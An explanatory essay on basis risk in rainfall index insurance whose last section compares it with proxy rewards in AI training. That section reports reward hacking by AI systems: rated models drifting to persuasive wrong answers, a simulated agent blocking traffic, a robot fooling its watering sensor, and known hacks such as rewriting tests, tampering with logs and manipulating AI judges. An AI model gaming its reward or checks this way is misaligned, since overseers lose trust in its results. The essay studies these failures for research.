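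Winter cover is profitable partly because the trigger is a percentage of normal rainfall, and winters are dry. For a research ranch in Nebraska, 90 percent cover would pay out after a shortfall of 0.058 inches in November–December, compared with 0.763 inches in May–June (Carlson, Walters and colleagues, 2017, *Risk Implications from the Selection of Rainfall Index Insurance Intervals*). A twentieth of an inch of rain in December makes little difference to the grass, especially on sandy soil, where the water may drain away before spring.

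The subsidy adds to the attraction because months with more variable rainfall have higher premiums, as farmdoc daily (2024) explains, and the government pays a percentage of the premium. Suppose each premium equals the expected payout and the government pays 51 percent of it, the rate for 90 percent cover. The rancher then gains an average of $2.55 from a summer period with a $5 premium and $7.65 from a winter period with a $15 premium. From 2007 to 2019, buyers paid about $1.33 billion after subsidies and received about $2.30 billion, according to figures in *Review of the Pasture, Rangeland, Forage Rainfall Index Crop Insurance Program* (Coble, Goodwin and colleagues, 2020), written for the US Department of Agriculture.

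Carlson and her co-authors compared six combinations of insured periods at two Nebraska ranches, using 12 years of forage records from one and 15 from the other. At both, insuring only growing-season months reduced the variance of income, while insuring November–December and January–February increased it. At one ranch, this winter combination produced the highest average income. At the other, the most profitable combination was September–October with November–December, which slightly lowered risk, so the most profitable choice does not always increase risk.

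Advisers openly discuss how to seek higher payouts. K-State Agronomy eUpdate's *Annual Forage Insurance Part 2*, a guide to a related policy, lists maximising expected payouts as one possible strategy and says some insurance agents have tools for it. Oklahoma Farm Report mapped results across the southern United States for 2017–2024 and suggested that areas where the insurance already paid well did even better when buyers chose periods with more uncertain rainfall.

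Most ranchers, however, have not followed the winter strategy. Fuller, in *Participation and Interval Selection in Pasture Rangeland and Forage Insurance*, studied county data for 2016–2024 and found that most policies and insured acres were for growing-season months. Coverage of other months grew, but buyers' net gains from those months did not rise to match. Fuller concludes that off-season cover offers negligible long-term benefit over growing-season cover. This is hard to reconcile with the Oklahoma results, though those come from one state, and Fuller's nine years are a short record for rainfall.

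Buyers can also use growing-season cover to collect frequent payouts. According to Coble and his co-authors, 70 to 90 percent of policies paid something in most years, partly because buyers can insure so many periods. If each period has an independent 40 percent chance of paying, a rancher who insures two periods has a 64 percent chance of at least one payment, and a rancher who insures six has a 95 percent chance. Six periods cover the whole year, but in 96 percent of counties rainfall had a significant effect on forage in five months or fewer.

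### Buying when the forecast is bad

Even buyers who can't choose which months to insure can profit if they know more about the coming season than the premium reflects. Suppose a contract costs $20 and pays $100 in one year out of five. A forecast puts the chance of a payout at 30 percent in half the years and 10 percent in the rest. A farmer who buys only after a bad forecast pays $20 for cover worth $30. If everyone does this, the insurer has to charge at least $30, and the contract becomes poor value for anyone who wants cover every year.

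Ranchers in the US programme have an opportunity to exploit the index because premiums depend on rainfall records going back to 1948, while ranchers can see whether an El Niño is under way before they buy. *Climate Effects on Rainfall Index Insurance Purchase Decisions* estimated that choosing which periods to insure according to the phase of El Niño may bring higher returns than relying on the average of all years. The estimate does not show whether ranchers actually buy this way.

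The usual protection against buyers using forecasts is an early sign-up deadline. When Oklahoma State published its guide, ranchers had to sign up by 15 November for the following year. That was more than nine months before the September–October period, too early for most forecasts to be much use, but less than seven weeks before January–February. An earlier deadline would protect the insurer better, but ranchers would have to choose their cover before they knew how many animals they would keep or which fields they would graze, so the policy might fit their losses less well.

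### What it costs to protect the measurement

Contracts can guard against tampering by taking their data from a source with no stake in the payout. An independent calculation agent, such as the outside firm that checked Jamaica's bond after Hurricane Melissa, also works out the payment. This protects against an insurer or buyer who alters the figures, but not against a blocked gauge, because the agent calculates correctly from a false reading. Using an independent source also ties the contract to whatever that source measures, which may be rainfall across a 17-mile cell even though what the rancher loses is grass.

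Using several sources makes tampering harder. If a contract pays on the median of three gauges, a cheat has to alter two of them. But the median also excludes a real dry patch recorded only by the gauge nearest the farm, so this protection against fraud adds spatial basis risk. Sources can also disagree without any tampering. Four sets of officials supply rainfall data in Maharashtra, and the title of IndiaSpend's *A 54 mm disagreement in rain data foxes Maharashtra* indicates how much their figures can differ.

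Someone also has to compare the sources before the deadline for reporting anomalies. In several disputes over harvest data, a committee checked the figures against satellite and weather data, according to a government reply in India's upper house of parliament (Rajya Sabha, 2025). But if nobody reports an anomaly within seven days, the insurer is taken to have accepted the data. Although a short limit speeds up claims, a fraud like the one in Colorado would come to light years after the deadline.

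Buyers can do some of the checking themselves when records are open, as the farmers in Churu did. According to the USDA Risk Management Agency (2026), the US programme was due to switch to NOAA rainfall data on 31 August 2026, which ranchers can open in a spreadsheet. The agency is also looking into adding more weather stations, which would reduce the influence of each gauge.

India now estimates some yields with YES-TECH, which the Press Information Bureau (2026) credits with making claims fairer and faster. Down To Earth's *Beyond the lens* explains that it combines satellite images, weather data and models as an alternative to cutting sample plots, and that Madhya Pradesh has used it for three years. People at the field can't interfere with such an estimate as they can with a crop cut. But the satellite estimates of Kenyan maize described earlier had a correlation of only 0.5 with weighed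 harvests, so an honest crop cut may still be more accurate.

Limits on how ranchers spread their cover across the year address legal exploitation. Coble and his co-authors recommended that ranchers put at least 25 percent of their cover in each period they choose, up from 10 percent, which would limit them to eight months a year. They opposed prescribing the months, because the ones that matter vary even within a county. From 2027, ranchers can put no more than 25 percent of their cover in January–February, according to the USDA Risk Management Agency's *Rainfall Index Crop Insurance Policy Changes* (2026). Oklahoma's most profitable combination would break this rule, although its 60 percent share for November–December would still be allowed. The cap also limits ranchers in places like California, where winter rain does grow the grass.

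Another 2027 change requires anyone insuring grazing land to have a stake in enough livestock to reach a quarter of the average stocking rate. This should stop people from insuring pasture they barely use, but it could also exclude a rancher who has sold most of the herd because of drought.

Some reforms would discourage one kind of abuse but reward another. Coble and his co-authors suggested a policy that pays what 90 percent cover would, but only when rainfall is below 70 percent of normal. This would eliminate payments for trivial shortfalls. But the policy would pay nothing at 70 percent of normal and over a fifth of the insured value at 69 percent, so a policyholder could gain a lot of money by slightly obstructing the gauge.

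A hurricane's air pressure is a much harder index for policyholders to exploit. Jamaica's government could not alter it, or wait for a storm forecast before deciding which part of the sea to insure. An index is safe from exploitation only to the extent that policyholders cannot affect the measurement or choose among measurements.

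## What have buyers been told about the gap?

Sellers call index contracts insurance, and most people take that to mean they will be paid if they have a loss. An index contract doesn't guarantee this, so accountants, insurance supervisors and economists have disagreed about whether it should be called insurance.

### Is it insurance?

Clarke explained in 2011 that the International Financial Reporting Standards treat a contract as insurance only if the policyholder must be harmed before it pays. Otherwise it is a derivative, a financial contract whose value depends on something else, such as a price or a temperature. A rainfall contract pays whether or not the crop failed, so it counts as a derivative. American accounting rules also classify it as one.

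Clarke thought this distinction explained much of the low demand described earlier. Jensen and colleagues warned that organisations promoting index contracts without measuring basis risk could end up selling lottery tickets as insurance.

The main argument for calling index products insurance is legal protection. In its *Issues Paper on Index-based Insurances, particularly in Inclusive Insurance Markets* (2018), the International Association of Insurance Supervisors expects licensed insurers to provide any index cover sold to individuals, which gives buyers the same protection as other policyholders. Supervisors also worry that if people mistake an unregulated product for insurance, its failure could damage trust in the whole market.

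*Uncertain waters* (Garcia Ocampo and Lopez Moreira, 2024), a paper from IAIS and the Bank for International Settlements, gives two conditions for calling a contract insurance. The buyer must stand to lose money if the triggering event occurs (an insurable interest), and the trigger should be closely correlated with the buyer's potential losses.

Insurable interest alone is a weak test. IAIS asks that buyers expect to lose at least as much as they receive when the insured event occurs. Suppose a farmer loses $100 in one season out of three, and the index is unrelated to those losses. The farmer still loses $33 on average in seasons when the index triggers, so a contract that pays $30 passes the test while giving no protection. The correlation condition should exclude this contract, but it sets no minimum correlation.

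According to *New York Enacts Parametric Insurance Law* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Clark Hill, a US federal rule protects insurance from regulation as a swap, a type of derivative. To be sure of that protection, a contract must pay only on proof of loss, and no more than the value of what the buyer stands to lose. Garcia Ocampo and Lopez Moreira report that US regulators have accepted drone footage or a customer's text message as proof. Requiring proof can prevent some unneeded payouts, but it doesn't help a buyer whose loss the index missed.

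A government can regulate index contracts as insurance and still require sellers to describe them as contracts that pay based on a measurement. That would keep buyers protected without encouraging the false expectation that the contracts cover their actual losses.

### Two errors, but often one explanation

At a minimum, the IAIS expects sellers to explain that a buyer can have a loss and receive nothing. Supervisors agree less about whether sellers should also mention that a buyer can receive a payout without having a loss. One concern is that a buyer who hopes to profit from such payouts may no longer seem to have an insurable interest, which gives sellers a legal reason to mention only the missed payouts. But buyers need to know about both errors, because their premiums also pay for the payouts made without a loss. Kilimo Salama, a Kenyan scheme, told farmers about both.

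Some complaints about basis risk come from a simpler misunderstanding. A farmer may have a bad season that doesn't reach the strike, just as a loss under ordinary insurance may be smaller than the deductible. IAIS describes a scheme that addressed this by offering several strikes at different prices. Farmers could see that the cheaper contract covered only "very bad" years and that covering "bad" years cost more. The choice made the limit easier to understand, even if nobody bought the more expensive contract.

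IAIS also advises project sponsors to find out what farmers consider a bad year before designing the contract. Asking them may cost less than teaching thousands of people a definition that doesn't match their own.

### Past payouts and remembered bad years

A back-test applies a contract's rules to past weather and lists the years in which it would have paid. ODI, a development think tank, reports that Craig Thorburn of the World Bank recommended at a conference in Dakar comparing that list with the years farmers remember as bad. The comparison requires no statistics, but it can mislead if farmers have forgotten when a drought occurred, or remember a year as bad because of locusts, which a rainfall contract does not cover.

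Clarke and colleagues found that Indian farmers were unlikely to know even what their contracts would have paid in recent years. Because most farmers had to buy the cover and state governments chose the insurer, companies had little reason to make contracts simple. The researchers proposed that every weather contract include a ten-year history of the payouts it would have made, much as banks must quote interest rates in a standard form. They cited a pilot in Ethiopia by Hill and Robles (2011) in which such disclosure improved farmers' understanding.

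A ten-year history is too short to show how good an index is. Suppose serious losses come once in five years on average, and each year is independent. If the index misses a third of those losses, the chance of a missed loss in any given year, r, is 1/15, and the chance that a ten-year history contains no missed loss is (14/15)¹⁰, or about 50 percent. If the index misses two thirds of them, the chance is still 24 percent, so many farmers would see a history with no missed losses for an index that misses most of them.

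The history can also make a contract look better than it is. Clarke and his co-authors acknowledge that insurers could choose contracts that would have paid well over the past ten years but have a low expected payout in future. They still think the benefits to buyers would outweigh this drawback. IAIS also allows a back-test to use the data used to design the index. A contract tends to look better on that data than on other data, as in the Niger study described earlier. The history would be more informative to buyers if it marked which years the designer had used.

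Better understanding and higher sales are different results. Clarke and his co-authors report only better understanding for Ethiopia. In Madhya Pradesh, training raised purchases for one season, but the trained households later knew no more than others. If an index tracks losses poorly, an explanation that buyers understand should reduce sales, so a seller who judges explanations by sales may drop the honest one.

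### How a possible non-payment changes demand

*Compound-risk Aversion, Ambiguity and the Willingness to Pay for Microinsurance* found that many cotton farmers in southern Mali dislike compound risks. Elabed and Carter measured this in games with 331 farmers in Bougouni, an area where insurers were offering a contract with low basis risk. According to Carter's *Behavioral Insights for Index Insurance*, the games used the language of cotton insurance, and the farmers played for real money, earning about $4 on average.

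In the first game, farmers chose how much cover to buy under a contract that never failed, and their choices showed how cautious they were. The second game added a basis risk of 20 percent, and the researchers asked what farmers would pay to remove it. Someone who dislikes compound risk will pay more than their caution alone would explain.

*Managing Basis Risk with Multi-scale Index Insurance* estimates by simulation that this aversion reduces demand for a conventional index contract by about 13 percentage points. The games did not test different descriptions of the same contract, so they cannot show how much of the aversion a clearer explanation would remove.

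In *Greatly Value Certainty*, Serfilippi, Carter and Guirkinger tested a different description with cotton farmers in Burkina Faso, who greatly valued a contract presented as including a rebate of the premium. The researchers connect this with the Allais paradox, people's tendency to give certain outcomes more weight than standard theory allows. In ordinary insurance the premium is certain and the payout is not, so people with this preference may feel the cost too strongly.

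A rebate doesn't necessarily change what anyone receives. Suppose a contract costs $20 and pays $100 when the index triggers. A seller could instead offer to return the $20 premium and pay another $80, for the same total of $100. Either way, a farmer whose loss the index misses is $20 worse off. The refund discussed earlier is different because it goes to farmers after a missed loss, which raises the lowest amount they can end up with.

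This kind of wording could help farmers accept a good contract they would otherwise refuse. It would work just as well for a bad contract, so the contract's quality needs a separate check.

### A minimum standard for the contract itself

Farmers can't judge the quality of an index by reading the policy, just as they can't judge seed by looking at it. Carter and Chiu (2018), in *A Minimum Quality Standard to Ensure Index Insurance Contracts Do No Harm*, point out that governments certify improved seed by testing how well it germinates and yields, while nobody tested index insurance. By 2017 practitioners had come to see the lack of standards as a fundamental concern, according to AMA Innovation Lab (2018), the UC Davis research programme where Carter and Chiu worked.

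Without a standard, good contracts may not survive. In *The Way Forward*, Carter and Chiu note that a better index costs more to develop and supply, and that farmers need many years to notice the difference. An insurer that provides a better index may therefore be unable to charge more for it. They warn that an unregulated market can settle into a "junk equilibrium", in which insurers sell poor contracts and few people buy them.

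Carter and Chiu's proposed standard compares a farmer's expected utility with and without the contract, taking account of its price, its failures and the household's income. A contract passes if farmers are better off with it. When a government or donor pays the premium, they also compare the contract with giving farmers the same money in cash.

The earlier example of a farmer with $150 and a possible loss of $100 shows how the two tests differ. Again, the index misses a third of losses, the premium multiple m is 1.25, and utility is logarithmic. The table gives the guaranteed income that would leave the farmer equally well off.

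| What the farmer has | Equivalent guaranteed income |
|---|---|
| No insurance | $104.0 |
| Cover for 10% of the loss, paid for by the farmer | $104.4 |
| Cover for 50% of the loss, paid for by the farmer | $101.8 |
| Cover for 50% of the loss, paid for by a donor | $125.3 |
| The same premium, $20.83, in cash | $127.4 |

The same index passes the first test with a small amount of cover and fails it with a large amount. When a donor pays, half cover is much better than nothing but still worse than cash. A certificate would therefore have to specify the amount of cover and the price as well as the index. It would also depend on how cautious the certifier assumes farmers are. A contract that suits the average farmer could still harm the most cautious farmers or those farthest from the gauge.

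The test requires data on household income or consumption as well as the records used to design the index. In Nepal, Carter and Chiu's team collected these data from about 600 households for about $15,000, or $25 each. That is cheap for a national scheme but could be expensive for a pilot with a few hundred customers. Donors and governments can monitor a contract more simply with the indicators from Morsink and colleagues, which include the catastrophic performance ratio.

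Carter and Chiu suggest that a public body could certify contracts, as agriculture ministries do for seed, or a private organisation could, as UL does for the safety of electrical products. They also took part in a meeting on Quality Index Insurance Certification (QUIIC), a programme to put minimum standards into practice. *Agriculture service holds quality index insurance certification meeting*, by RCMRD, a mapping centre in Nairobi that helps implement the programme, lists the cost of data among the difficulties. Participants also asked how insurers could know whether they were using the right satellite data, which suggests that farmers are not the only ones who cannot judge an index.

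### What the rules require

Supervisors' guidance has mostly been advisory. The 2018 IAIS paper recommends giving customers a summary of the back-test, and giving governments and organisations such as lenders an analysis of how the contract would perform in different scenarios. Papers of this type do not set binding expectations. *Index Insurance Best Practices for Insurance Regulators and Practitioners in the Pacific* (2022) still described the supervision of index insurance as being at an early stage.

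Garcia Ocampo and Lopez Moreira surveyed 12 supervisory authorities and seven market participants in mid-2024 about non-agricultural disaster cover for households and small businesses. A third of the authorities applied general insurance law to these contracts, a quarter had specific rules, and another quarter relied on legal opinions. The rest used pilots or other exceptions. Most had no specific requirements for choosing an index. Many had organised educational workshops or asked insurers to disclose how they calculated triggers, but buyers can't learn from either measure how often the trigger fails.

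Recent laws and proposals have begun to address disclosure. New York's law, signed in December 2024, requires disclosures in applications for parametric insurance. According to the law firm Clark Hill, buyers must be told that the product supplements ordinary insurance and does not replace it. This disclosure corrects one misunderstanding but includes no measure of basis risk.

Maryland General Assembly's *Senate Bill 95* (2026) would have gone further. It would have required insurers to give individuals and small businesses a one-page, plain-language description of basis risk, and to include at least two numerical examples of it in their written offers. Insurers would also have had to report "basis risk incidents" to the state every year, though the bill did not define an incident. An insurer that never assesses losses would know only about those its customers reported, so a low count might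 mean only that few people had complained. The bill did not pass, according to LegiScan's *MD SB95* (2026).

Peru's insurance supervisor published a draft regulation on parametric insurance in June 2026. DLA Piper's *Peru’s insurance authority proposes a regulation on parametric insurance* (2026) explains that insurers would have to describe basis risk in the policy, the technical note and the product guide, train their sales staff to explain it, and analyse how closely the measurement tracks actual losses. But the draft limits sales to public agencies, large companies and other organisations with enough technical capacity, and it excludes agricultural yield indices, so it would not help the small farmers who most need an explanation.

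### Who learned first, and who could stop the sale

A farmer is often the first to know when an index misses a loss, but one missed loss does not prove the index is bad. Insurers and designers can compare many places and years. ODI reports that insurers, brokers and modellers study basis risk but often do not share the results.

Some insurers may also have used weather forecasts against their customers. Clarke and colleagues mention reports that Indian insurers set prices from historical weather, then shortened the sales period when forecasts suggested payouts were likely and lengthened it when they did not. In the forecasting example from the previous section, a farmer who could buy only after a good forecast would pay $20 for cover worth $10.

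| Who | What they can learn | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Farmer | Whether the contract paid after their own loss | Stop buying, unless a loan makes cover compulsory |
| Insurer or designer | How the index performed across places and years | Redesign or withdraw the contract |
| Government or donor | Results across the scheme, if they ask for them | Change insurers or stop paying |
| Supervisor | Back-tests and complaints, if insurers submit them | Restrict or ban sales, where the law allows |

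Farmers who buy voluntarily can stop buying. In a three-year study in Andhra Pradesh that Clarke and his co-authors cite, only 28 percent of buyers bought cover in more than one year. Some may have stopped because of basis risk, though others may have lacked cash or disliked the price. Borrowers in India's compulsory scheme could not opt out. Even a government may depend on the other party to the contract, as Malawi did when it asked African Risk Capacity to correct the model.

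Sometimes a failure comes to light only after a disaster. In the Indian state of Nagaland, a pilot insurance scheme paid nothing despite heavy rain and floods. Garcia Ocampo and Lopez Moreira report that the payout threshold was too high because the satellite data used to set it differed greatly from conditions on the ground and from the national weather agency's records. Someone could have compared the satellite data with the agency's records before the sale.

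When an index fails to match farmers' losses, the people running the scheme sometimes pay them anyway. ODI reports that the R4 Rural Resilience Programme compensated insured farmers in Ethiopia and Senegal in 2015 after the trigger did not match their losses. IAIS says some schemes set money aside for this. In another scheme, the partners agreed that farmers deserved payment but could not agree on who should pay, and the project collapsed.

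Chile's draft rules of September 2024 would let its financial regulator ban the marketing of any parametric policy. Insurers would have to justify the link between the index and probable damage, and send the regulator monthly marketing information. As Garcia Ocampo and Lopez Moreira describe it, the draft does not require a regular count of losses that brought no payout, which the regulator would need to decide when to impose a ban.

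## How far does the comparison with AI rewards hold?

Much of what insurers know about basis risk also applies to proxy rewards. The main limit of the comparison is that training changes the behaviour the score measures, while an insurance contract doesn't change the weather.

### Matching the parts

In AI research, "policy" means the rule a system uses to choose what to do in each situation. The base policy is the one training starts from, such as a language model's policy before it is trained on people's ratings.

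| Index insurance | AI training |
|---|---|
| Index, such as rainfall at a gauge | Proxy reward, such as a rating |
| The farmer's loss | How far the system falls short of the true objective |
| The area and years that supplied the records | The base policy |
| Missed loss | Bad behaviour that scores well |
| Unneeded payout | Good behaviour that scores badly |

These pairings are inferences from the two literatures. The least obvious is between the contract area and the base policy. An insurer fits an index to records from certain farms in certain years and has little evidence about how it works elsewhere. Designers likewise have evidence for a proxy reward only where they have seen it track the true reward, usually in behaviour like that of the base policy. In Malawi, the index failed after farmers switched to faster-growing maize, but they did not switch to affect a payout. With an AI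 system, the training itself can move behaviour outside the range of the evidence.

A missed loss is also easier to notice than bad behaviour that scores well. The farmer knows the crop is dead, but a person who rates a false answer highly may never find out that it was false.

### How training can break a correlation

Suppose people rate a language model's answers. They give 0 to plainly wrong answers, 2 to right answers, and 3 to answers that are wrong but very persuasive. The table shows how the mix of answers might change as training raises the average rating.

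| Stage | Plainly wrong | Right | Wrong but persuasive | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45% | 50% | 5% | 1.15 |
| After some training | 0% | 95% | 5% | 2.05 |
| After more training | 0% | 0% | 100% | 3.00 |

Before training, the correlation ρ between the rating and whether the answer is right is 0.80. This would be high for an insurance index, since the Indian weather products described earlier had a correlation of 0.14 with losses.

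The first stage of training replaces plainly wrong answers with right ones, so the ratings and the answers both improve. The only wrong answers left are then the ones with the highest rating, so the correlation between rating and correctness is −1, even though the raters' standards haven't changed. From here, the average rating can rise only if persuasive wrong answers replace right ones, and when it reaches its maximum, every answer is wrong.

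*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes similar cases from real experiments, in which the true reward at first rose with the proxy, then suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising.

Farmers can also make an index track their losses less closely, for example by planting a crop that needs rain at a different time. But a rainfall contract gives them no reason to search for a crop whose failures the rain gauge would miss. The ranchers who chose which months to insure are a closer parallel to AI training, because they looked for the choices that paid best.

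### Defining a proxy by its correlation

Researchers have found it hard to define reward hacking precisely. If a designer rewarded a system for the opposite of what they wanted, training would lower the true reward. Few people would call this hacking, because the score was never a reasonable proxy. A definition also needs a threshold for how bad the result has to be.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use the base policy for both purposes. They count a score as a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward in the situations and actions that the base policy produces. This correlation, ρ, has the same formula as the correlation between losses and payouts.

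Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy did, so the designer would have been better off without the training.

This definition lets the proxy and the true reward differ by any amount in situations that the base policy never reaches. It also covers scores learned from ratings. For example, if the average squared error of a learned score is at most 20 percent of the variance of the true reward, its correlation with the true reward is at least 0.8. That result holds only for behaviour like the base policy's.

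Laidlaw and his co-authors tested the definition in five simulated settings. In each, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but optimising the proxy made the true reward much worse.

| Setting | Proxy reward | True reward of base policy | After optimising the proxy | After training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | Average speed | −2.28 | −57.38 | −0.93 |
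| Epidemic | Leaves out political cost | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | Puts the cost of insulin first | −72.6 | −599.0 | −43.4 |
| Language model | Small learned model of human preferences | 16.37 | 9.16 | Not tried |
| Tomato watering | Number of plants that look watered | 5.86 | 2.35 | 8.54 |

In the traffic simulation, the AI system controls some of the cars where a slip road joins a motorway. The true reward depends on how long journeys take. With ordinary human driving, higher speeds go with shorter journey times, so average speed is a sensible proxy. The trained system learned to stop a car on the slip road permanently. Traffic on the motorway then flowed freely and the average speed rose, but the cars stuck behind the stopped one never arrived.

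The tomato robot did something more like tampering with a rain gauge. It stood in a sprinkler, and from there every plant appeared to be watered.

These results show that a good correlation can break under optimisation, but not how often this happens. The traffic, epidemic and glucose simulations came from an earlier study that had used them as examples of reward hacking. The language-model result has a further weakness because its "true" reward was only a better proxy, a larger learned model of human preferences. The researchers did not train on this model because they found that a system could hack it too.

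### What a correlation can guarantee

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, calculate the least true reward that a newly trained policy can earn, given how closely the proxy tracked the true reward beforehand:

true gain ≥ ρE − √(1 − ρ²) × √(χ² − E²)

The terms are as follows.

- The true gain is the new policy's average true reward minus the base policy's, in standard deviations of the true reward under the base policy.
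- ρ is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the base policy.
- E is the rise in the average proxy reward, in standard deviations of the proxy under the base policy.
- χ² (chi-squared) measures how far behaviour has shifted. For each combination of situation and action, divide its frequency under the new policy by its frequency under the base policy. If nothing has changed, every ratio is 1. χ² is the average squared distance of these ratios from 1, weighted by the base policy's frequencies.

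χ² can never be less than E², because a policy has to shift at least that much to raise the proxy by E.

Suppose ρ is 0.8 and training raises the proxy by one standard deviation, so E = 1. If χ² is 1.5, the guaranteed gain in true reward is 0.8 − 0.6 × √0.5, or about +0.38. If χ² is 4, it is 0.8 − 0.6 × √3, or about −0.24. The proxy rises by the same amount in both cases, but in the second the system's behaviour has moved so far from the base policy that the true reward could have fallen.

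The guarantee is positive only while χ² is less than E² ÷ (1 − ρ²), which is about 2.8 in this example. In insurance, 1 − ρ² is the share of variance that remains under the best amount of cover. With ρ = 0.8, that share is 36 percent, however much the farmer wants a payout. In AI training, the same 36 percent determines how far behaviour can shift before the guarantee disappears.

When the proxy is weak, even a small shift removes the guarantee. With ρ = 0.5 and E = 1, the guarantee disappears once χ², whose smallest possible value is 1, exceeds 1.33. With the Indian weather products' correlation of 0.14, it would disappear at 1.02.

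A negative guarantee means only that the true reward may have fallen, given the correlation. In the example of the rated answers, the first stage of training has E = 0.85 and χ² = 0.86. The guaranteed gain is 0.46, but the actual gain is 0.90, since the share of right answers rises from 50 to 95 percent. By the end, E has reached 1.74 and χ² has reached 19, and the guaranteed and actual changes are both −1.00. Liu and his co-authors prove that there is always some true reward consistent with ρ that produces exactly the guaranteed figure, so a better guarantee would require more information about the true reward.

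Laidlaw and his co-authors had already derived a slightly weaker guarantee, which gives +0.33 and −0.25 in the example with E = 1. Both guarantees become negative at the same value of χ², so the newer one increases the guaranteed gain but doesn't let a policy safely move any further.

Both guarantees require the new policy to do only things the base policy sometimes does. If the system does something entirely new, the old correlation provides no evidence about it, and the true reward could be arbitrarily low. The stopped car is close to such a case, because human drivers hardly ever stop on a slip road and stay there.

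The guarantees also depend on ρ, which nobody can calculate without measuring the true reward. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ρ may only be possible to estimate approximately and that there is no principled way to choose it. In their experiments, they tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case result. The values they kept ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose. An insurer with loss records is in a better position, but few insurers have collected them.

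### Noise and distortion

Economists who study pay have long distinguished two faults in a performance measure, noise and distortion. Noise is the effect of events that the worker can't control. Distortion is a mismatch between the actions that raise the measure and the actions that the employer values. Kaarbøe and Olsen (2006) set out this distinction in *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives*, drawing on George Baker (2002).

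Suppose a teacher can spend effort on helping pupils understand or on drilling them for a test. Both raise test scores equally, but the school values only understanding. Baker measures distortion by the angle θ between two lists of numbers, one showing how much each kind of effort adds to the true value and the other how much it adds to the measure. An undistorted measure has an angle of zero. Here the lists are (1, 0) and (1, 1), so the angle is 45 degrees.

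In the simplest version of the model, the best bonus per point is:

bonus = (length of value list × length of measure list × cos θ) ÷ (length of measure list² + cost of risk)

The cost of risk is the worker's risk aversion multiplied by the variance of the noise. Without noise, the best bonus in the example is 0.5, and the teacher puts equal effort into teaching and drilling. If extra effort becomes harder in proportion to the effort the teacher is already making, the school and teacher together gain half of what they would if the school could reward understanding directly. If noise raises the cost of risk from 0 to 2, the best bonus halves to 0.25. The teacher puts less effort into both tasks, but still spends half of it on drilling.

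Noise is therefore a reason to reward a measure less strongly, while distortion misdirects effort. For a farmer with a rainfall contract, basis risk is almost entirely noise, because the farmer cannot affect the index. Ratings of AI answers contain both noise and distortion. Presumably, random disagreements between raters would average out over enough ratings, but a shared liking for confident answers would not.

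Baker's work also suggests why a measure can be useful until someone is rewarded for it. A school can learn from its pupils' standardised test scores as long as it doesn't pay teachers for them. Similarly, the comparison with insurance is closest when a developer uses a score only to check a finished AI system. The system doesn't adapt to the check, so the developer can count missed failures much as an insurer could count missed losses.

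That separation is hard to maintain. Kaarbøe and Olsen point out that teachers may teach to the test even without a bonus, because good scores can lead to later pay rises or better classes. A developer who never trains on a test, but releases whichever version of a system scores best on it, also puts some pressure on the score.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

The general idea is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes his original 1975 remark that a statistical pattern tends to collapse when someone uses it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens. The insurance examples in the table are inferences from cases described earlier.

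| Form | What goes wrong | Insurance example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing the highest score also selects for lucky errors in the score | The best of 20 useless indices seems to fit past losses |
| Extremal | The usual relationship fails at extreme values | More rain helps the crop until it causes a flood |
| Causal | Raising the proxy does nothing for the goal, because one did not cause the other | Pouring water into a gauge doesn't water the field |
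| Adversarial | Someone games the proxy | A rancher covers the gauge to get a payout |

*Embedded Agency* illustrates the regressional form with a basketball team that picks players by height alone. Tall players tend to be better, but the tallest available is probably not the best. This form is the easiest to correct, because the team can work out how much height usually matters and discount it accordingly. The extremal form is harder to anticipate, because the relationship between the proxy and the goal may hold well at first and then change sharply, as it did with the persuasive wrong answers in the earlier example.

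*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an AI example of the causal form. Informative answers may be both longer and better, so a learned score may come to reward length. Training then produces longer answers that are no better. The paper left out the adversarial form because its models were too weak to manipulate the score deliberately, and it warned that its results might not hold for stronger models. AI systems have since become much more capable, and Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, list rewriting tests, interfering with logs and manipulating an AI judge as known types of reward hacking.

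The harm from optimising a proxy depends partly on how large its errors can get. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call Goodhart's law weak when pushing the proxy too far is merely useless for the goal, and strong when it is harmful. They prove that the outcome depends on how likely very large gaps between the proxy and the goal are (the tail of the distribution). A long tail makes harm more likely. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) continues this work without assuming a particular method of training.

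In insurance, extreme readings on a gauge that nobody has tampered with come from the weather, and the index may even track losses somewhat better at those extremes. AI training instead searches for high scores, so if the proxy has a few very large errors, the search is likely to find them.

### Could a proxy be impossible to hack?

Skalse and his co-authors call a proxy unhackable if a policy that scores higher on it never earns less true reward. They illustrate this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the owner rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, although it is worth less. If the owner rewards the attic and the bedroom, a higher-scoring choice of rooms is never worth less, so this proxy is unhackable.

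But this safety depends on the robot making definite choices. Suppose one robot cleans the attic half the time and does nothing the rest of the time, while another always cleans only the kitchen. The first is worth 0.5 on average and the second is worth 1, but their average proxy scores are 0.5 and 0, so the proxy ranks the worse robot higher.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If a system may choose at random between actions, a proxy is unhackable only when it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or when one of the two gives every policy the same value. This is because mixing a good policy with a bad one in different proportions produces every value in between. If the proxy and the true reward differ at all in how much better they rate one policy than another, some mixture will be better than another policy under one and worse under the other. The result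 still holds when only policies with high proxy scores are considered. Useful unhackable proxies always exist if the system can choose only from a fixed, finite list of different policies, but most training methods do not work from such a list.

The result is less alarming than it sounds because, under the definition used, a single reversal makes a proxy hackable, even if it involves behaviour that training would never find. Skalse and co-authors stress that a hackable proxy is far from certain to lead to hacking. They cite experiments by Pan and co-authors, who optimised hand-made proxies in nine settings and found reward hacking in five.

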